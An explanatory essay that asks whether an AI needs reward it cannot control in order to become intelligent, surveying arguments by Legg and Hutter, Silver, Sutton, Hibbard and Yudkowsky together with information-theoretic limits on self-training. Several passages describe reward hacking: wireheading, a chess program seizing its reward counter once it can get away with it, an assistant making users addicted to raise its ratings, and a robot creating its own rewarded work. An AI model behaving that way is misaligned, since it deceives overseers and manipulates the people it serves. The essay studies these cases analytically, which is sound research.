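# Whether an AI needs positive and negative feedback it cannot control in order to become intelligent

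## The claim, its parts and the terms needed to judge it

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems acquire their abilities by learning. A program starts out bad at a task, receives feedback on how it performed, and changes a little each time until it performs well. Some people argue that no system can become intelligent without positive and negative feedback that it cannot control. A pupil who marks their own exams can award themselves full marks without studying. According to this argument, a machine that controlled its own feedback could do the same and would learn nothing.

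Three separate claims sit inside that argument:

1. *The information claim.* A learner needs an outside signal, meaning feedback that depends on facts the learner has not itself determined, such as the next word of a text, the result of a game or a person's judgement.
2. *The reward claim.* The signal has to be positive and negative. It must score what the learner did as good or bad, as reward and punishment do, and no other kind of information can take its place.
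3. *The control claim.* The learner must not be able to set the signal while it is still developing.

Evidence can refute one of these claims without refuting the others. Suppose a program became intelligent purely by guessing the missing words in books. The reward claim would be false, because nothing rewarded or punished the program. The information and control claims could still be true, because the books are an outside signal that the program cannot alter. If a program became more capable using a reward computed entirely from its own confidence, that would count against the information claim. If a program could overwrite its marks and still learned well, that would count against the control claim.

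The word "needs" can also mean two things: that learning is impossible without such a signal, or only that learning without it is slow and patchy. One clear counterexample would refute the first reading, while testing the second requires comparing how much different learners learn. The claim about control applies only while the system is learning, so a system that gained control of its feedback after learning from it is not a counterexample.

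### Intelligence, and competence that nobody learned

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) condenses definitions of human intelligence by well-known psychologists into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Most of those definitions stress learning and adaptation, because nobody can prepare an agent in advance for everything it might meet. The claim requires a similar sense of intelligence, which is competence across many tasks, gained by learning. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of learning is enough here. *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* (Vedaie, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) quotes his definition, under which a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, on some measure, improves with experience.

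The words "gained by learning" exclude two kinds of system from the claim. Engineers could in principle write a competent system by hand, rule by rule. They could also copy the settings of a trained system into a new machine, which would immediately be as able as the original without having received any feedback of its own.

Legg and Hutter's formal definition of intelligence includes reward, but the reward claim does not follow from it. They included reward to give the agent a goal. A goal fixed in advance would limit each agent to that one goal, and a goal explained in words would presuppose that the agent understands language, so they added a separate channel carrying a single number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, distinguishes reward as evaluation, which measures how well an agent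 performs, from reward as feedback, which the agent learns from. For example, an examiner needs marks to tell which of two students is better, but the students may not have needed marks in order to learn.

### How feedback changes a learner

*Feedback* is any signal that arrives after a system acts or predicts and that changes how it acts or predicts next time. In most modern systems, feedback changes a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, in a formula that turns inputs into outputs. Training nudges each weight up or down, and there are three usual methods for choosing the direction.

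In supervised learning, somebody supplies the right answers. A toy system might predict an output by multiplying its input by one weight, *w*. If *w* is 2 and the input is 3, the prediction is 6, but suppose the given answer is 9. A *loss* is a number measuring how far the prediction is from the given answer. Here it can be the squared difference, 3² = 9. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes with *w*, here −18, so raising *w* slightly lowers the loss. Increasing *w* to 2.18 changes the prediction to 6.54 and reduces the loss to about 6.05. Training a large network repeats this over millions of examples, adjusting billions of weights at once.

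Prediction of unlabelled data uses the same arithmetic, but no one has to write the answers. The training program hides part of the data, the system predicts it, and the hidden part serves as the correct answer. A language model, for instance, assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69.

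Reinforcement learning is used when nobody can supply the right answer but something can score an attempt. The learner tries an action, receives a number called the *reward*, and does more of what scored well. Training changes the *policy*, which is the part of the learner that chooses actions or outputs.

A loss of the kind just described comes from comparing the guess with the correct answer, so it shows how the guess should have differed. A reward scores only what the learner tried, so it doesn't show whether something else would have scored better. Calling a high loss a punishment would ignore this difference. Every learner that gets corrected would then count as punished, and the reward claim would have almost no content of its own.

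### Two buttons

An example small enough to calculate by hand illustrates reinforcement learning. A learner can press either of two buttons, A and B. Exactly one button is good, and it stays the same throughout. The learner does not know which one it is, and before the first press each is equally likely. After every press the learner receives a grade, 1 for the good button and 0 for the other.

The policy here is just a probability *p* of pressing A. One standard way to train it keeps a running preference *h* for A over B, starting at zero, and sets

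*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*h*)),

so that *p* starts at one half. After a press of A, the training rule adds (grade − ½) to *h*; after a press of B, it subtracts (grade − ½). Suppose the learner presses A and gets a 1. Then *h* rises to 0.5 and *p* to 0.62. Had the grade been 0, *p* would have fallen to 0.38. If A is in fact the good button, ten presses take *p* to 0.993, whichever buttons the learner happened to press, because a 0 for pressing B moves *h* exactly as far as a 1 for pressing A.

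The grade of 0 acts as a punishment, even though it is not negative, because the rule compares every grade with ½. Grades of 101 and 100, compared with 100.5, would train the policy identically. So "positive and negative" in the reward claim should mean better and worse than some point of comparison, since the designer can choose the number's sign.

With only two buttons, a single grade identifies the good one, so this example makes rewards seem more informative than they usually are. If only one button in a hundred is good, a grade of 0 rules out just the button that was pressed. A teacher who named the good button would leave the learner nothing to search for.

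### The feedback channel and four degrees of control

Some machinery always turns what happened into the number that trains the learner. The *feedback channel* is all of that machinery, including sensors, graders, code and memory. In the two-button case, it includes the contact under each button, the program that looks up which button is good, and the memory that stores the grade. In larger systems, the main part is often what *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the implemented reward function, which is software that turns information about the state of the world into one number. Developers often train that software on human judgements, which makes people part of the channel.

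Kumar and colleagues put the matter in a formula. Write *D* for the feedback that the grader meant to give and *D̃* for the feedback that reaches the learner. Then, leaving out a term for any question the learner asked,

*D̃* = *c*(*S*, *D*),

where *S* is the state of the world and *c* describes whatever the channel does to the message on the way. Textbook treatments of reinforcement learning assume that *D̃* always equals *D*. In practice *c* may depend on things the policy can act on, and so may the grader's own judgement. *Control of the channel* is the policy's ability to change the feedback other than by changing how well it does the task. It comes in degrees.

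| Degree of control | What settles the feedback | The two-button version |
|---|---|---|
| None | Facts and a grader that the policy cannot affect | Only pressing the good button earns a 1 |
| Choice of situations | The same, but the policy picks which tasks it meets | There are many pairs of buttons, and the learner can keep returning to a pair it has solved |
| Feedback from the learner's own states | A fixed calculation on the learner's surprise, confidence or similar | The grade is the probability the learner gave to the button it pressed |
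| Direct setting | Whatever the policy writes | The learner types in the grade |

People routinely choose which situations they face. For example, a student who attempts only easy questions will get good marks and learn little, but cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one.

Feedback from the learner's own states, or *internal reward*, is harder to classify as controllable or uncontrollable. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey of such methods, splits the learner's surroundings into an external part, which holds the task, and an internal part, which computes the reward. How much control the policy gains over the reward depends on how the reward is calculated. A reward based on surprise at a camera's images depends on what the camera shows as well as on the learner, while one based on the learner's confidence can rise without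 any change outside the learner.

Language models that grade their own work come closest to direct setting. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives the example of training methods that turn a model's criticism of its own output into training data, and the paper's worry is that such models gain "potential control over reward signals". "Potential" is the right word. If a frozen earlier copy does the grading, then training the policy leaves the grader as it was, and the policy can at most learn what the grader likes. If the same changing weights produce both the answer and the mark, far less holds the mark in place. (Researchers use the word *wireheading* for raising the measured reward by acting on the channel instead of doing the task.)

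### Inside the machine and still out of reach

A feedback signal can come from inside a system without being under the learner's control. A thermostat, for example, has the thermometer, the target temperature and the boiler switch in one box. An ordinary thermostat does not learn, because the gap between target and reading works the switch by a fixed rule. Suppose the manufacturer adds a part that learns how early to start the boiler, and trains it on the size of the gap at seven in the morning. This feedback is computed entirely inside the box, but the learning part can shrink the gap only by getting the house warm on time. If the learning part could also change the target, it could set the target to whatever the thermometer reads at seven, reducing the gap to zero while the house is still cold.

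*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on the formal framework, states the usual rule in reinforcement learning that anything an agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore outside the agent, as are a person's muscles. Reward is also outside the agent, even though the body presumably computes it. This holds even if the agent knows exactly how its reward is computed, because it may still be unable to change the computation.

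Hunger is the natural version of the thermostat. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* defined reward as, roughly, an outcome's ability to restore the body's internal balance, and Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review the theory that grew from it. The body has a set point *H\**, and the drive *d*(*H*) measures how far its present state *H* is from that point. The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive,

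*r* = *d*(*H* before) − *d*(*H* after).

Suppose an animal has a single variable, stored energy, with a set point of 10, and its drive is the distance from that point. If the animal is at 4 and eats 3 units, it moves to 7. Its drive falls from 6 to 3, so the reward is +3. If it eats the same meal at 10, it moves to 13, and the reward is −3. The body's own state thus determines whether the same food is a reward or a punishment. An animal normally cannot make itself full by an internal act. It has to find food and eat it, and it does not control whether there is food to find. Hunger is therefore an outside signal in the sense of the information claim, even though every step of the calculation happens inside the body.

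Such a signal doesn't require a teacher either. Vedaie and colleagues observe that reward in the textbook framework seems to require a third party who decides what counts as good. No person decides this for hunger. The animal's policy doesn't decide it either, which is the fact that matters for the control claim.

Designers can build machines the same way. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a design by the company's then chief AI scientist, in which a cost module outputs one number for the agent's discomfort. Part of the module is hard-wired, and training cannot change it. A trainable critic alongside it predicts its future output, and the acting part looks for actions that keep the cost low. Another module may adjust the cost to suit the task, so only the hard-wired part is protected from change.

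Conversely, a policy can influence a signal that comes from outside the machine. Kumar and colleagues describe an automated assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. If the assistant gets the user dependent on addictive games, it raises its ratings by changing the person who gives them, because the user becomes easier to predict and to please.

None of this yet supports the control claim, although two of the works above can seem to. The textbook chapter says the agent must not be able to change its reward arbitrarily, because the reward defines the task. Legg and Hutter write that complete control over reward would make their framework meaningless, since a perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward forever. They suggest that a separate goal system is a more accurate picture. Both works give conditions for posing a well-defined problem and scoring an agent on it.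 These conditions don't establish whether a learner that broke them would fail to become competent, which depends on how learners behave.

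## The arguments for and against, as their authors made them

### Learning what nobody could build in

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made the case for reward in its bluntest form. Hibbard, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), wrote that reinforcement learning is essential to intelligence. He credited the argument to Eric Baum's book *What is Thought?*, which came out the same year. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

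1. An intelligent creature has to meet its needs in places that nothing prepared it for. People evolved in the tropics and learned to find food and warmth in the Arctic.
2. To manage that, it must tell good outcomes from bad ones and work out which of its actions led to which outcome.
3. Learning from good and bad outcomes is reinforcement learning.
4. Therefore intelligence needs reinforcement learning.

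Step 2 involves telling good from bad and working out which action led to which outcome, known as the credit assignment problem. Only the first task obviously requires reward. The second requires a model of cause and effect, which Hibbard thinks brains can learn by predicting what their senses will report. He treats this as reinforcement learning because he counts accurate prediction as a reward. The argument then holds, but mostly because he uses the word "reward" this way. If a prediction error is a loss and not a reward, then on Hibbard's own account a large part of a mind comes from something other than reward.

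Hibbard also cites studies that found reinforcement learning algorithms at work in mammals' brains. These studies are evidence about how brains learn, but they don't show whether intelligence could develop without reinforcement learning. He was more specific about language, expecting most of the reinforcement for learning it to come from other brains acting as teachers. Language models later learned language by predicting text, without a teacher reacting to what they produced.

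Two years later, Hibbard (2006) made a more modest claim in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He called reinforcement learning critical to reaching intelligence "with a feasible amount of computing resources", but clearly not the whole answer. This is the weaker reading of "needs", on which learning without reward is possible but too slow. It is the better claim because people can test it by measuring the computation used. Hibbard didn't measure this, but pointed to Baum's experiments, in which groups of learning programs governed by economic principles learned well from reward. Such results show that one method works, but not that the alternatives need more computation.

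### Enough is not the same as needed

In *Reward is enough*, the best-known defence of reward, Silver, Singh and two colleagues at DeepMind (2021) proposed that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". They argued that a creature in a rich enough world cannot get much reward without perception, memory, planning and social skill. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger, for example, has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. The researchers also conjectured that a powerful learner would acquire these abilities in practice through trial and error.

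"Reward Is Enough" argues that almost any reward could produce intelligence. An agent that got +1 for every round pebble it collected might study tides, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting corporation. The paper's main evidence is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. Its reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and from that it learned the openings, tactics and endgames of Go. The same method also worked in chess.

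These arguments are all about whether reward is sufficient for intelligence. It may be sufficient without being necessary, just as a bus may be enough to get somebody to work without being the only way to get there.

For the same reason, most of the paper's critics don't refute the claim that intelligence needs reward. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) complains that the DeepMind group repeats its thesis instead of offering specific evidence for it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that a single number is too little and that rewards should have several components. *Reward is not enough* (2022) rejects reward maximisation as an explanation of intelligence, and cites a finding that some desirable tasks have no reward function of the standard kind. If these critics are right, intelligence takes more than maximising a single number, but it might still need reward.

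One critic, Samuel Allen Alexander, touches on necessity in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* (2021). He observes that the DeepMind argument generalises from a list of abilities, which leaves out designing reinforcement learning agents. He also doubts that anyone has shown that people are literally reward learners, since it isn't clear whether the punishment for touching a hot stove arrives at the fingertip, when the signal reaches the brain, or after the brain has interpreted it. If people turned out to be intelligent without learning from reward, the reward claim would be false.

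Silver and colleagues argue in two places that feedback is necessary. One is in their definitions, where they write that "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible". They are referring to long or endless streams of experience, in which feedback given only at the end would come too late to help, so the learner needs some along the way. They also say that an effective agent may learn about the world in other ways, by predicting what it will observe and by watching other agents.

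Their other argument supports reward by ruling out the alternatives. Prediction helps an agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions. An agent that imitates people may never get beyond what people already do. A fixed set of data seldom contains the answer to a new problem. Even a vast record of squirrels gathering nuts, for example, is unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester.

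But they say only that prediction fails "in isolation", so their argument doesn't cover prediction combined with other things. Someone who has learned the streets of a town by wandering around can work out which way to turn when a friend asks them to come to the station. Knowing the streets and the destination is enough, although neither would be enough alone, and nobody ever rewarded this person for turning left. One could still describe the walk as maximising a reward, such as closeness to the station. *Reward 2022* (2022), a set of lecture slides, quotes an older proposal by Richard Sutton, one of the four, that all goals and purposes can be thought of in this way. Even if they can, describing finished behaviour in terms of reward doesn't show that a reward signal produced it.

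### When the definition already contains reward

A shorter route to necessity is to define intelligence by reward. Legg and Hutter do this with a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here Υ is the intelligence of an agent *π*. The sum runs over every computable environment *μ* whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K* is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. An agent that earns no reward in any environment has an intelligence of zero.

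This doesn't make reward necessary for developing intelligence. In the formula, an agent is a rule that turns its history so far into a next action, and Legg and Hutter leave open how the agent works internally. The score doesn't depend on how the agent acquired its rule. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would do extremely well in the chess environment, but its total score would be very low, only because it can do nothing else.

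The formula does create a subtler dependence on reward, because an agent has to respond to reward to score well across environments, however it was built. Suppose two environments carry equal weight, look identical and each last for ten button presses. In one, button A gives a reward of 0.1 per press and button B gives nothing; in the other, the rewards are swapped. An agent that ignores reward and always presses A scores 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, an average of 0.5. An agent that presses A once and switches to B if it gets no reward scores 1 and 0.9, an average of 0.95.

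That happens because reward is the agent's only clue to its goal in Legg and Hutter's framework. If the rewarded button were labelled, an agent that could read would collect 1 in both places without reacting to a single reward. This partly supports the reward claim, since a newborn animal or an untrained network can't read labels and needs some other way to learn its goal. But learning the goal is a much smaller task than acquiring the competence to reach it.

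Chen (2026) compared six definitions of intelligence in *On the universal definition of intelligence* and judged reward an inadequate measure, partly because the same reward doesn't measure different minds fairly. For example, a program playing a puzzle game pursues only points, while a person may give some up for fun. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. This definition has no formula for reward, but "benefit" still implies that outcomes can be good or bad. Choosing between such definitions can't establish what a learner needs in order to develop.

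### Goals and ground truth

Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, has since argued that reward is necessary for learning how to act. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him about why he thinks language models are a dead end. Sutton said that a learner needs some way to tell right from wrong, and that for actions only a goal provides one, because the right action is the one that gets reward. He said that a language model has no goal, so nothing makes one reply right and another wrong. With "no ground truth", the model has nothing to learn from while people use it. He did not accept predicting the next word as a goal, because predicting words does not influence which words come next.

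Patel objected that predicting and then adjusting to the surprise is exactly what these models do. He is right about training, where the loss depends on a next word that the model did not choose. Sutton answered that the next word shows what a person said, not how the world responds to the model. That difference is real, but it is less clear when the text itself records a response. The next line in a transcript of a conversation is often the other person's reply, and in a laboratory report it may be the result of the experiment.

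Sutton also conceded that people can learn about the world by predicting what will happen and then seeing what does, which gives them ground truth. When Patel asked whether reward carries enough information to learn everything from, Sutton replied that an agent's model of the world is "not learned from reward". He said it comes from everything the agent senses, of which reward is a small but crucial part. This narrows his argument a good deal, because he accepts the information claim in full and needs the reward claim only for choosing actions.

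A language model can still acquire a goal later. Patel pointed out that models given the goal of solving mathematics problems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that such a model has the goal of finding the proof, but he considered mathematics a special case because its rules are known in advance, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world behaves.

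By the following year his complaint had shifted. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton stressed that a language model's weights stop changing once it goes into use. Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, said that any amount of training beforehand is fine and the real disagreement is over letting models learn afterwards. He mentioned a few products, such as the programming tool Cursor, whose makers do keep updating the weights. This is an argument for learning all the time, and it would apply equally to a system that kept learning from prediction alone.

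The same interview contains a better argument for reward, based on how children learn to control their muscles. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell the child how to move their tongue to make a particular sound. If Javed moved his mouth and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, he would make a different sound. The child therefore has to find the right movements by trying them.

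This rules out copying the correct movements, because nobody can give them to the child. It doesn't quite prove that the child needs reward. A child hears both the word and its own attempt, so it can compare the two sounds. If it has learned from babbling which movements make which sounds, it can work out which movements would produce the sound it wants. The difference between the sounds then serves as a loss. The child still needs to hear what it actually said.

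### When the learner can reach the counter

None of these arguments gives much support to the claim that an AI must be unable to control its feedback in order to become intelligent. *Reward is enough* assumes this by following the textbook rule that reward is part of the agent's environment.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a reason why an AI must not control its own feedback. In his example, developers train a chess program to push a counter in its memory as high as possible, and they raise the counter whenever the program wins. Alexander says this works only "when you can't reach into your own skull and change the counter directly". Once changing the counter is easier than winning, the program learns to do that instead of learning to play chess.

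The argument assumes that training strengthens whatever raises the number, that changing the number directly is easier than playing well, and that the program will discover this. But the second and third premises may become true only late in training. For a beginner that moves its pieces at random, finding and overwriting the counter would usually be much harder than winning a game. In Alexander's own story, the system plays good chess while it is weak and seizes the counter only when it is powerful enough to get away with it, by which time it is already intelligent.

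Alexander's point supports the control claim only if a beginner can change the counter, as it could if pressing one key on the keyboard added a point. Then all three premises could hold from the first day, and the program might never learn chess. Showing whether that always happens would take proofs or experiments, and Alexander offers neither.

Yudkowsky had cited Hibbard's proposals as an example of technical failure. In a 2006 email, Hibbard asked him whether he meant that reinforcement learning cannot produce intelligence, or that it produces an intelligent system that is unfriendly to people. Yudkowsky's example was a superintelligence, trained to value human smiles, that covers the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that such a machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a face from a picture. This is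 a weak reply, because a machine could know the difference and still want the pictures. But Yudkowsky's example does not show a failure to produce intelligence, since a machine that can rebuild the galaxy is plainly intelligent.

Chen's paper describes a milder case. A robot rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes dirties the clean ones so it can wash them again. This would annoy its owner, but the robot gets more and more practice at washing. It controls which tasks it meets but not whether a shirt comes out clean.

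### Feedback that a reasoner gives itself

Years before that exchange, Yudkowsky (2001) argued in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that a mind doesn't need built-in pain and pleasure. He wrote that pain, in its most basic form, makes a mental event less likely to recur if it led to harm. He argued that a system that understands causes can do this for itself to serve whatever goal it has, and he called this "deliberate feedback".

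His example is an AI that wants to cross a room, gets distracted and trips over a banana peel. The AI reasons that the distraction caused the fall and that the fall delayed it. It raises the priority of the internal routines that had suggested looking at the floor and lowers the priority of those that drew its attention elsewhere. If it has broken a toe, it works out that more stress would make the break worse and keep it from crossing other rooms, so it walks carefully and arranges a repair. It could also do things that pain and pleasure can't, such as improving a routine that failed but nearly succeeded.

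The AI in this example did not choose its fall, even though it hands out its own rewards and punishments, which looks like the most extreme form of control over feedback. It observed that it was on the floor and late. If it could decide that it had reached the far side of the room, it would have nothing to correct. It also had its goal before the episode began. The goal and the fall together determine which changes make sense, and the AI's freedom to write whatever it likes into its own priorities does no harm as long as it reasons from both.

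Yudkowsky adds that much of what pain and pleasure do would follow even without this kind of self-inspection, from a goal together with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose the AI gives a 20% chance to the hypothesis that the floor is littered, in which case it falls on half the crossings it makes without looking down. Otherwise the floor is clear and it falls on 5% of them. Its overall chance of falling is then

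0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14.

If a fall costs 10 seconds, not looking costs 1.4 seconds on average. Looking down costs 2 seconds, so the AI doesn't bother. Then it falls. By Bayes' theorem the chance that the floor is littered rises to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.04) ≈ 0.71,

and the chance of falling on the next crossing rises to about 0.37. Not looking now costs 3.7 seconds on average, so from now on the AI looks. The fall has changed its behaviour just as a punishment would have, but no reward signal arrived. The AI changed a belief, and its goal did the rest. For a system of this kind the reward claim is false, while the information claim still holds, because without the fall the AI would never have started looking.

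The argument doesn't explain how a system that can't yet reason becomes able to, because the AI in the story can already reason about causes, inspect its own routines and plan. Yudkowsky admits that in evolution, before general intelligence arose, deliberately directed feedback "would have been impossible". He says an automatic system is an enormous advantage for an unintelligent organism that has no feedback at all. The calculation with Bayes' theorem requires less than the story does, but it still starts with a goal, a list of hypotheses and a way of working out consequences. The argument does succeed against the claim that a mature mind must run on reward.

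Yudkowsky's answer to the worry about the counter has the same limit. He argues that an AI imagining a future in which its goal system has broken down and is flooding it with pleasure will judge that future by its current goals. Its reaction, he writes, will be "Uh oh" and not "Oh boy!" That may well be true of a system that chooses by looking ahead. But Alexander's chess program is still in training, which pushes it towards whatever raised the counter last time, whether or not the program would have approved of it beforehand.

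Hibbard replied to Yudkowsky that reinforcement learning is simply a framework for separating an AI's motives from its means, and that Yudkowsky makes the same separation whenever he discusses an AI's goals. In that broad sense, anything with a goal is a reinforcement learner, including the AI with the banana peel, and the two men hardly disagree. The claim worth arguing about is the narrower one that an AI must receive numerical feedback that changes its policy.

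### How much of the work the reward does

Richard Loosemore made a different argument against reward in a mid-2010s essay, *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* He accepted that reward can train small circuits with clear signals and short tasks, but denied that it could be the overall controller of a mind. His model of reward learning comes from behaviourism, the school of psychology that dominated from the 1930s and explained a rat's lever-pressing by a strengthened link between lever and food. Most human action, he argued, doesn't fit this model. A student endures years of poverty at college and then gets a good job, without ever having been rewarded with a job for going to college before. Behaviourists coped with such cases by adding other mechanisms, such as memories of past actions that the mind could review. Eventually, Loosemore says, the added mechanisms accounted for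 the behaviour on their own, and psychologists stopped mentioning the reward.

He also wrote that the computing needed for reward learning explodes as the task gets harder, and put it at tens of thousands of processor cores for Go or Atari games. He forecast that an artificial rat able to get by in the real world would take more than all the processing power on the planet, that cooking a meal would take all the computing power in the local cluster of galaxies, and that matching Winnie the Pooh would mean turning every molecule in the universe into a computer. He concluded that intelligent systems controlled by reward learning were a fiction.

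Later results have contradicted that conclusion. The same general method that mastered Go also mastered chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues describe robots that were rewarded for successful grips and learned to separate objects, adjust their hold and follow a moving target. Patel's example is harder to reconcile with the forecast, because a model that wins an olympiad gold medal is well above the level of Winnie the Pooh. However, the olympiad models don't test the forecast quite as Loosemore stated it, because they had learned from an enormous amount of text before anyone rewarded them for correct answers.

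Sutton's description of an agent in the 2025 interview supports the part of Loosemore's essay about machinery. Sutton's agent has four parts: a policy, a component that builds up a picture of the current situation, a model of what actions lead to, and a value function, which predicts how well things will turn out. An early commenter on Loosemore's essay made a similar point while trying to rebut it. The commenter wrote that the simplest reward learner predicts future reward and takes the action with the highest prediction, and that any method of prediction will do. In that case, most of the intelligence is in the predicting.

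Sutton handles long delays before a reward with temporal difference learning, in which a learner treats a change in its own prediction as feedback. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, captures a piece, and raises the estimate to 0.7. The rise of 0.2 rewards the capture at once. A student who passes an exam, and now expects a better job, gets the same kind of early reward.

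The learner in such a system gets nearly all its feedback from its own predictions, but it can't reward itself by growing ever more optimistic, provided that somebody else decides who won. If the program's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.7, that is a change of +0.2, and if the program then loses, the prediction drops to 0, a change of −0.7. The two changes add up to −0.5, which is the result (0) minus the opening prediction (0.5), and this total would be the same whatever the program had predicted in between. Loosemore was right that the reward is a small part of such a machine, but here it fixes the total feedback the machine gives itself.

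## Mathematical results on what a learner must be told

The arguments for and against reward often depend on what a learner could find out without a grade, and information theory can put a number on that. One *bit* is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, so the learner in the two-button example starts out missing exactly one bit, namely which button is good. More generally, if a yes-or-no fact is true with probability *q*, the uncertainty about it, called entropy, is

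*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

This is 1 when *q* is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The *mutual information* between two things is the average fall in uncertainty about one of them when somebody learns the other. Write *X* for which button is good and *G* for the grade. Then

*I*(*X*; *G*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *G*),

where the last term is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains after seeing the grade.

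A perfect grader leaves no uncertainty, so its grade carries the full bit. Suppose the grader is right only 90% of the time. If the learner presses A and gets a 1, A is good with probability 0.9. Either grade leaves *H*(0.1), or 0.47 bits, of uncertainty, so it carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the grader's errors are independent, a second press adds about 0.21 bits.

The grades from a grader that is right 50% of the time carry no information. A grader that is wrong 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits per grade, as much as one that is right 90% of the time, but only a learner that knows the grader is usually wrong can use them, by reversing each grade. The training rule from the two-button example takes grades at face value, so this grader would steer it to the bad button. If the learner had no idea whether its grader was usually right or usually wrong, it could not work out which button was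 good from any number of grades. A long run of 1s for pressing A would fit "A is good and the grader is usually right" exactly as well as "B is good and the grader is usually wrong", so the learner needs something other than the grades to establish which grades mean "good".

A grade that the learner gives itself carries 0 bits, because it depends only on the learner's own state and perhaps some random numbers, and none of these depends on which button is good. Training still changes the learner. If it always awards itself a 1, then under the same training rule each press of A raises its preference for A, and each press of B lowers it. Whichever button gets ahead is pressed more often and moves further ahead, until the learner rarely presses the other. By symmetry, half of all such learners end up on the bad button, which is no better than guessing.

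This calculation supports the information claim. It bears on the control claim only indirectly, because it concerns what the grade depends on and not who could have changed it. A learner that is able to overwrite its grade but leaves it alone still gets the full bit. (Whether overwriting would be its best policy is a separate mathematical question.)

### Training on one's own output

A learner with a single grade could reread it, write an essay about it, or train a successor on the essay. None of this can add information about the buttons, by a theorem called the data processing inequality. If *Z* depends on *X* only by way of *Y*, then

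*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

Suppose the grader that is right 90% of the time sends its grades through a clerk who copies 90% of them correctly. The learner now sees a correct grade 82% of the time, because 81% of the time neither makes a mistake and 1% of the time both do and the mistakes cancel. The information in each grade falls from 0.53 bits to 0.32.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. Let *D* be the training data and *Z* the trained model. What the two together reveal about *X* is the same whichever one counts first:

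*I*(*X*; *D*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *D*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *D* | *Z*).

Training computes *Z* from *D* and random numbers, so *Z* adds no information about *X* once *D* is known, and the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so *I*(*X*; *Z*) cannot be larger than *I*(*X*; *D*).

The same reasoning applies to a language model that trains on its own writing. Say the model at round *t*, *Z*ₜ, writes practice questions and answers, and training on them produces *Z*ₜ₊₁. If nothing else enters the loop, then

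*I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ),

where *X* is whatever the model is supposed to learn. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, call this limit "Generative Containment". They also deal with a complication, which is that the new model usually starts from the old model's weights as well as its text. This makes no difference, because the text came from those weights and random numbers, so the weights and the text together reveal no more about *X* than the weights alone. The result holds for every way of generating text and every way of training on it, so a cleverer algorithm would not get round it.

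Wang and colleagues also measured a decline in such loops, but the inequality alone does not predict one. It sets only an upper limit, which a loop that stayed at the same level would satisfy. Li and colleagues call collapse "a predicted outcome", but predicting it also requires assuming that finite samples and imperfect training lose something every round.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) works out a simple case of that loss. A model trained perfectly on unlimited text from its predecessor would be a copy of it, but a finite sample introduces random error. Diversity here is the probability that two of a model's answers to the same question differ. If each new model copies the frequencies in *N* sampled answers, each round removes on average a fraction 1/*N* of the diversity. With ten samples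 per round, less than half is left after seven rounds, and eventually only one answer remains, whether or not it is right. Zenil and colleagues point out that this is a model of repeated copying, not of neural networks in general.

### How much has to come from outside

An outside signal *S*, such as a proof checker or a test that runs a program, raises the ceiling. Li and colleagues write the new limit as

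*I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *Z*ₜ).

The added term is what the signal reveals about *X* that the model does not already contain. They conclude that the signal must stay stable and not shift freely with the model. That is sensible engineering advice, but the formula requires less. If a judge drifted with the model but still looked up some facts, the added term would stay above zero. The ceiling drops back only if the signal comes to depend on the model alone.

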